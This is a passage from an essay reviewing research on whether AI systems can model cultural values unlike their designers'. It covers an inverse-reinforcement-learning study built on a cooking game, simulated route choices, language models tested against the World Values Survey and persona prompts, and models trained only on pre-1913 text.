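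Sarma and Hay also hope that a very capable machine could find common ground between cultures whose values seem to conflict. They imagine two friends who disagree about whether to eat Indian or Italian food. One really wants something spicy and the other wants noodles, so a Thai restaurant would suit them both, because their underlying wishes are compatible. But knowing what lay behind Hilton's love of enclosure and Lecky's contempt for it might only show more clearly why they disagreed.

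The simplest way to find out why the woman fasts is to ask her. Her answer is also behaviour, and a perverse enough planner could make her say the opposite of what she values. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's accounts of their values can change with the order of the questions, and that people are often blind to their own biases. But to learn from her answer, we need only assume, as listeners ordinarily do, that she is mostly sincere and has a fair idea of what she is doing.

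Her answer could also supply a value missing from the designers' list. If she says that she fasts to pray better, they can add prayer. What people say can also explain behaviour that looks inconsistent. As Armstrong and Mindermann point out, people often fail to do what they want to do, so Christine may have wanted to keep her vow the whole time, even when she left her cell. A program that saw only her movements and assumed she was rational might infer instead that she stopped valuing enclosure when she left and started again when she asked to return. Developers of language models already use people's stated preferences as well as huge amounts of their writing, but only trials on real cultural data can show how well the models learn values that their designers do not hold.

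## How well do AI systems model values unlike their designers' own?

Reproducing a group's answers, predicting what its members will do in a new situation and explaining what they find worth pursuing are different abilities, and a machine might have one without the others. A table of old survey results is enough to reproduce answers. A program with ten years of data on a woman's fasting could predict when she would skip meals without being able to explain why. Renato Rosaldo could probably have answered a questionnaire about grief much as an Ilongot man would, but he took years to understand what older men hoped to gain from a raid. Sartre's claim is about the ability to explain, which is the hardest of the three to test.

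### Onions for a stranger

Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, tested whether inverse reinforcement learning could pick up a difference between two cultural groups. They recruited 300 adults in the United States, of whom 190 described themselves as White and 110 as Latino, to play a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Each player controlled a cook who had 60 seconds to make as much onion soup as possible. A second cook, in the other half of the kitchen, had to walk much further for onions and kept calling for help. The player could leave an onion for this cook on a counter between them, but lost time by doing so. (The second cook was a computer program, which the players did not know.)

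In the first round, Latino players gave away an average of 0.24 onions for every soup they delivered, and White players gave away 0.14. Oliveira and colleagues expected a difference in this direction because of earlier research. The difference is less than half the standard deviation within either group, so many White players must have been more generous than many Latino players. The groups also differed in other ways. Women made up 78 per cent of the White players and 52 per cent of the Latino players, and the researchers note that gender and political leaning influenced how people played. Both groups live in one country and share most of its institutions, so this is an easier case than a Shuar village or medieval Surrey.

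The researchers then trained a separate program on each group's play. They cut the recordings into 2,958 stretches, each running from when a player picked up an onion to when the player put it in a pot or on the counter. A neural network gave every moment a reward based on 18 numbers, such as where the cook stood and whether the other cook had an onion. The researchers adjusted the network until a program that maximised its rewards played much as the people had. The program trained on Latino players gave sharing more weight, relative to cooking, than the program trained on White players, reproducing a difference between the groups' average behaviour.

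To see whether the programs could generalise, the researchers rearranged the kitchen in six ways. The Latino-trained program valued sharing more in all six. They also gave both programs a new task, in which an agent with a good income decides at each step whether to give one unit of money to a poorer agent. Each program received a reward of 1 for every step on which it had money, plus 0.27 (Latino-trained) or 0.08 (White-trained) for every step on which the other agent had some. These last two values were the kitchen rewards for an onion in the other cook's hands. The poorer agent spends 1.2 units a step on average but earns only 2 units every eight steps or so, so without gifts it is nearly always broke. The Latino-trained program donated more often.

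Given the two numbers, this is what one would expect. The researchers had also decided by hand that money in the task corresponds to onions in the game. More importantly, the human players had used only the original kitchen, and nobody had asked them to donate money. The programs carried a learned preference into new situations, but the study does not show that Latino and White people would behave as the programs did. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge this for the donation task. They cite a study in which Maasai men played a standard economic game differently when the experimenter described it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition. (*PLOS One* published the study in December 2025. An earlier version appeared as a preprint, *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (2023).)

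The learned rewards also explain very little about why players acted as they did. A player might leave an onion to be kind, because the kitchen seemed unfair, or to stop the calls for help. Any of these motives could have produced the same number, and the researchers did not ask players about their beliefs or intentions.

### Right routes, wrong reasons

A program can even predict choices well while getting the reasons wrong. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) divides value learning into two stages. A program first learns what each value means in a particular setting from thousands of comparisons that state how much better one course of action serves the value than another. It then infers from an agent's behavior how much weight the agent gives each value. All the agents were simulated,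 so the researchers knew the right answers.

In one test, simulated drivers chose routes through part of Shanghai's road network according to sustainability (saving fuel), comfort and efficiency (saving time). One driver gave no weight to sustainability, a third to comfort and two-thirds to efficiency. The program estimated the weights at roughly 15, 40 and 45 per cent. Yet in 95 per cent of random pairs of routes, it picked the one this driver would prefer. Roads that save time tend to save fuel too, so the program inferred a concern for sustainability that the driver did not have. The error would hardly matter for predicting traffic, but it would matter to a city that used the estimate to judge whether he would welcome higher fuel taxes.

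The other test involved firefighters who balanced professionalism against saving lives at any cost. These values often conflict, so behaviour reveals more about their relative weight. The program recovered the weights to within about 0.002 and predicted more than 99 per cent of preferences correctly.

The conditions of both tests considerably favored the program. The simulated agents chose by adding up weighted values, as the program assumed. In the second stage, it also worked from the complete rule by which each agent acted, whereas a real observer would see only some of the agent's actions. The program also assumed that everyone means the same thing by each value. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues accept that this may be false in a multicultural society, whose members may all value justice but disagree about what it requires.

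### Forty countries on a map

Language models have much more than behaviour to learn from, because their training texts include a great deal of what people have written about their own values and other people's. Researchers usually test the models against the World Values Survey, which has asked people in many countries similar questions about religion, family and politics since the 1980s.

Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, tested four recent models on 40 countries. They used ten of the survey's measures, which place each country on a two-dimensional map. One dimension runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from a concern with physical and economic security to an emphasis on tolerance, equality and self-expression. For each question, they asked the model what share of a country's population would choose each answer, and averaged ten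 replies.

When no country was named, the models' answers were on average 0.49 to 0.62 units from the countries' real positions. Naming the country reduced the average distance to between 0.15 and 0.24 units. For comparison, the average country lies 0.40 units from the centre of the map.

| Model | Average error, with the country named | Years behind the latest survey | Share of real change reproduced |
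|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.153 | 4.5 | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.177 | 7.0 | 45% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.193 | 6.0 | 58% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.238 | 4.7 | 68% |

This is good evidence that current models can reproduce a country's average answers, though they were much less accurate for some countries than others. The average error was 0.09 for Iran but 0.40 for Thailand, and four of the five countries with the largest errors were in East and Southeast Asia. Older models seem to have distinguished countries less well. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that the models it tested put all countries close together near the middle of nearly every scale. The two studies used different measures, so comparing them does not show exactly how much models have improved.

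Three of the four models also overstated countries' commitment to self-expression. The texts on which all these models train are a likelier source of this error than the values of any particular group of designers. Self-expression values are strongest in rich Western countries, yet the largest error came from Qwen, which the Chinese company Alibaba develops.

The last two columns of the table concern time. When the researchers named a country but no year, the models' answers were often closer to an earlier survey than to the latest one. The researchers also asked for each country's values in the years of past surveys, going back to about 1999. For ten countries whose values had moved steadily in one direction, the models typically reproduced only about half to two-thirds of the movement. They overstated the movement in four countries whose values had barely changed, and they rarely reproduced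 the reversals in countries whose values had turned back.

Most countries in the sample had become more secular and more committed to self-expression, so a model could do fairly well by shifting every country in that direction. To test for this, the researchers compared each model's changes with the real changes in the same years, then shuffled the changes between periods and compared again. If a model had information about when a country changed, shuffling should make the match worse. Only Gemini's match got worse in every version of the test. Qwen produced the largest changes but showed no sign of tracking when countries had changed.

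*The Culture Within* (2026) also compared how similarly language models internally represent pairs of countries with how similarly people in those countries answer the survey. Across 43 countries, the correlations ranged from 0.28 to 0.54. Physical distance between the countries gave a correlation of 0.25, so the models' representations matched the survey at least as well as distance did.

All these tests compare models with national averages. Recluses were a tiny fraction of the people of thirteenth-century England. If someone had surveyed the country then, a model could have reproduced the results almost perfectly without indicating that anyone wanted to live in a cell.

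### Answering as an Egyptian

Developers often try to get a model to represent another culture by telling it to answer as a member of that culture. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) lists a 2024 study of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which such instructions brought answers closer to the survey in over 70 per cent of countries. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) asked whether role play is the best method. They put 101 questions from the survey to four newer models in seven languages, covering 13 combinations of language and country. In different trials, they told the model that the user came from the country, told it to answer as though it came from there itself, or asked it how someone from there would answer.

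The table shows how much each instruction reduced the distance between the model's answers and those of real people, relative to its ordinary answers in English. Distance is measured from 0 to 1, and the ordinary answers scored between 0.31 and 0.37.

| Model | User comes from the country | Model plays someone from the country | Model predicts someone from the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
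| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Asking for a prediction worked better than role play for every model except Claude, which did equally well with both. Gemini's score excludes about a fifth of the questions because it gave no usable answer to them. Similarly, a historian can work out what Hilton would have said about fasting without pretending to be him.

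These gains look small beside those that Daryani and colleagues found, partly because the tests differ. Wedgwood and colleagues asked for one answer to each question and compared it with the whole range of people's answers. If 62 per cent of Egyptians say yes to a question and 38 per cent say no, the closest a model can get is 0.38 away, by answering "yes". The map, by contrast, combines several questions into each dimension, so if a model portrays a country as too religious on one question and too secular on another, the errors partly cancel.

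The models improved most on religion. They also did well on countries such as Jordan, Egypt and India, where they had more room to improve because people's answers are far from the models' ordinary ones. They did worst on trust in institutions and on democracy. GPT-5.4, for example, missed the unusually high trust that Chinese people report in their institutions. The models seem to represent each country only roughly, but to get its best-known features right. Training on local texts did not obviously help. When asked to predict people's answers in Egypt, Jordan and Morocco, all four larger models moved closer to those answers, while Jais, a model built for Arabic, moved slightly away, which may be because it is smaller.

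The survey respondents gave their answers between 2017 and 2022, and the models' training data may include reports of the results. So the study tests how well models reproduce existing answers, though Wedgwood and colleagues call the task "forecasting". To test whether models can predict answers, researchers could record a model's predictions before the next round of the survey begins.

### The order of the options

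Surveys are a poor measure of a model's values if its answers depend on how the questionnaire is arranged. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 survey questions. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for an option's number instead of its text. These trivial changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between 15 countries' answers, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. A model could therefore appear to move from one country's values to another's because "very important" had moved from option 1 to option 4.

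Telling the models to answer as members of a culture did not work either. On average, their answers differed from people's answers 6.1 times as much as the answers of people in different countries differed from one another. An automatically improved prompt that included examples of real answers reduced this ratio to 1.9, so answers from people in another country were still closer, on average, than the models' answers.

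Khan and colleagues also re-examined a widely discussed claim that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than in others. The original researchers had made the model choose between, for example, saving lives in the United States and saving lives in Nigeria. Khan and colleagues also found a ranking of countries when they forced a choice, but when they offered "no preference" as an option, the model chose it for every pair. They conclude that the question format largely produced the ranking. The neutral answers don't prove that the model has no bias, since people with a slight prejudice might also choose "no preference" if they could. But reporting only the forced choices leaves out an important result.

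These models are now about two years old, and there is reason to worry less about prompt wording in later studies. Daryani and colleagues asked for the full distribution of a population's answers, and they cite earlier work in which the distributions that models gave for original and altered prompts correlated above 0.96. That is reassuring, though a high correlation can hide a consistent shift in one direction. Wording affects people too. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) describes a study in which models responded to changes in wording in ways that resemble known human biases. But a survey of people averages over thousands of respondents who misread or misjudge the question in different ways, while a hundred identical queries to one model may repeat the same mistake.

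### A model that stops in 1913

The survey covers only a few decades, and even for those, most of the models gave little reliable information about when values changed. For earlier periods, one option is to ask a modern model to imitate the past. Underwood (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, reports that after further training on period prose, a model's writing fooled an automated judge but not human readers. He warns that such models may bring present-day assumptions and norms into their portrayals of the past. A model that writes like an Edwardian could still have the moral outlook of 2025, and the period style might make that harder for a reader to notice.

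The alternative is to train a model from scratch only on text written up to a chosen date. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes one such model, TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters. To keep modern views out, its developers taught it to answer questions with answers taken directly from historical documents, rather than the usual examples written by modern people or models.

They tested the cutoff by measuring the models' perplexity on descriptions of 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. Perplexity is higher when a text is harder for a model to predict. A model that gives each word a probability of one in 20 has a perplexity of 20. Models trained only on old texts had higher perplexity on events after their cutoff, while the perplexity of Llama 3.1, a modern model, changed little across the period.

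This shows that the cutoff worked for knowledge of events, but not that the model expresses the values of 1913. Someone unaware of the First World War could hold any view about women's suffrage. Checking the model's values would be difficult because modern opinion polling began only in the 1930s, so there are no surveys from 1913 to compare them with. As a partial test, researchers could withhold some diaries and letters from the training texts and see whether the model predicts the judgements in them.

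Several other models of this kind exist. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) presents one for Classical Chinese, intended for research on historical language and knowledge cutoffs, and refers to another, talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1930. All of them depend on which texts have survived and been transcribed. TypewriterLM's developers say that very little historical text is available compared with what modern models use, and the shortage is worse for earlier periods.

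The gaps are also systematic. Most people in most periods could not write, and those who could were disproportionately men, clergy and officials. A model trained on English texts from before 1400 might learn a good deal from Hilton about the purpose of enclosure, but almost nothing from Christine Carpenter, who is known only from letters that churchmen wrote about her. Similarly, no ancient text records what most Greek slaves thought about slavery.

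A model trained on texts up to 1913 also has a problem with people who were already distant by then. Its training texts may well include both Hilton's book and Lecky's history of European morals. Asked about ascetics, it might answer that they were deluded. That answer would accurately reflect what many educated Victorians thought of the Middle Ages, but it would do little to explain what an anchoress wanted.

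### What would count as an explanation?

None of these studies set out to test whether a model can explain what people find worth pursuing. There are some hints that explaining this may be harder than reproducing people's answers. Wedgwood and colleagues mention earlier work in which a model, asked how someone from another country would answer, sometimes gave stereotyped justifications. The simulated driver in Shanghai shows that a program may predict choices accurately and still be wrong about the reasons for them. The study of Latino and White players, the only one here to learn values from what real people did, never compared its predictions for new situations with real people's choices.

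A current language model would probably give a good answer if asked why older Ilongot men took heads, because its training data very likely includes Rosaldo's essay or a summary of it. Repeating his explanation would not show that the model understood the men. A fairer test would use unpublished interviews and ask the interviewees to choose between the model's account and plausible alternatives. Models with an early training cutoff could also be useful. Evans-Pritchard's 1937 book cannot be in the training data of a model that stops in 1913, so researchers could give that model his field notes on the poison oracle and ask it to interpret them. If it failed, though, the reason might only be its small size.

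A machine could pass without sharing the values it explained. We can't infer how a language model will treat a user who asks for advice from its prediction of how Jordanians will answer a question about God. The programs in the kitchen, however, acted on the rewards they had learned, so they did adopt the values of the people they were trained on, or at least those that showed in how people handled onions. If those people had helped only cooks of their own race, and the programs could see the cooks' race, the programs would have learned to do the same.

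Oliveira and colleagues recognise this danger and suggest filters to stop such a system from learning prejudices or acting on them. This seems sensible, but someone has to decide which of a group's values are prejudices, and data from observing the group alone provides no basis for that decision.
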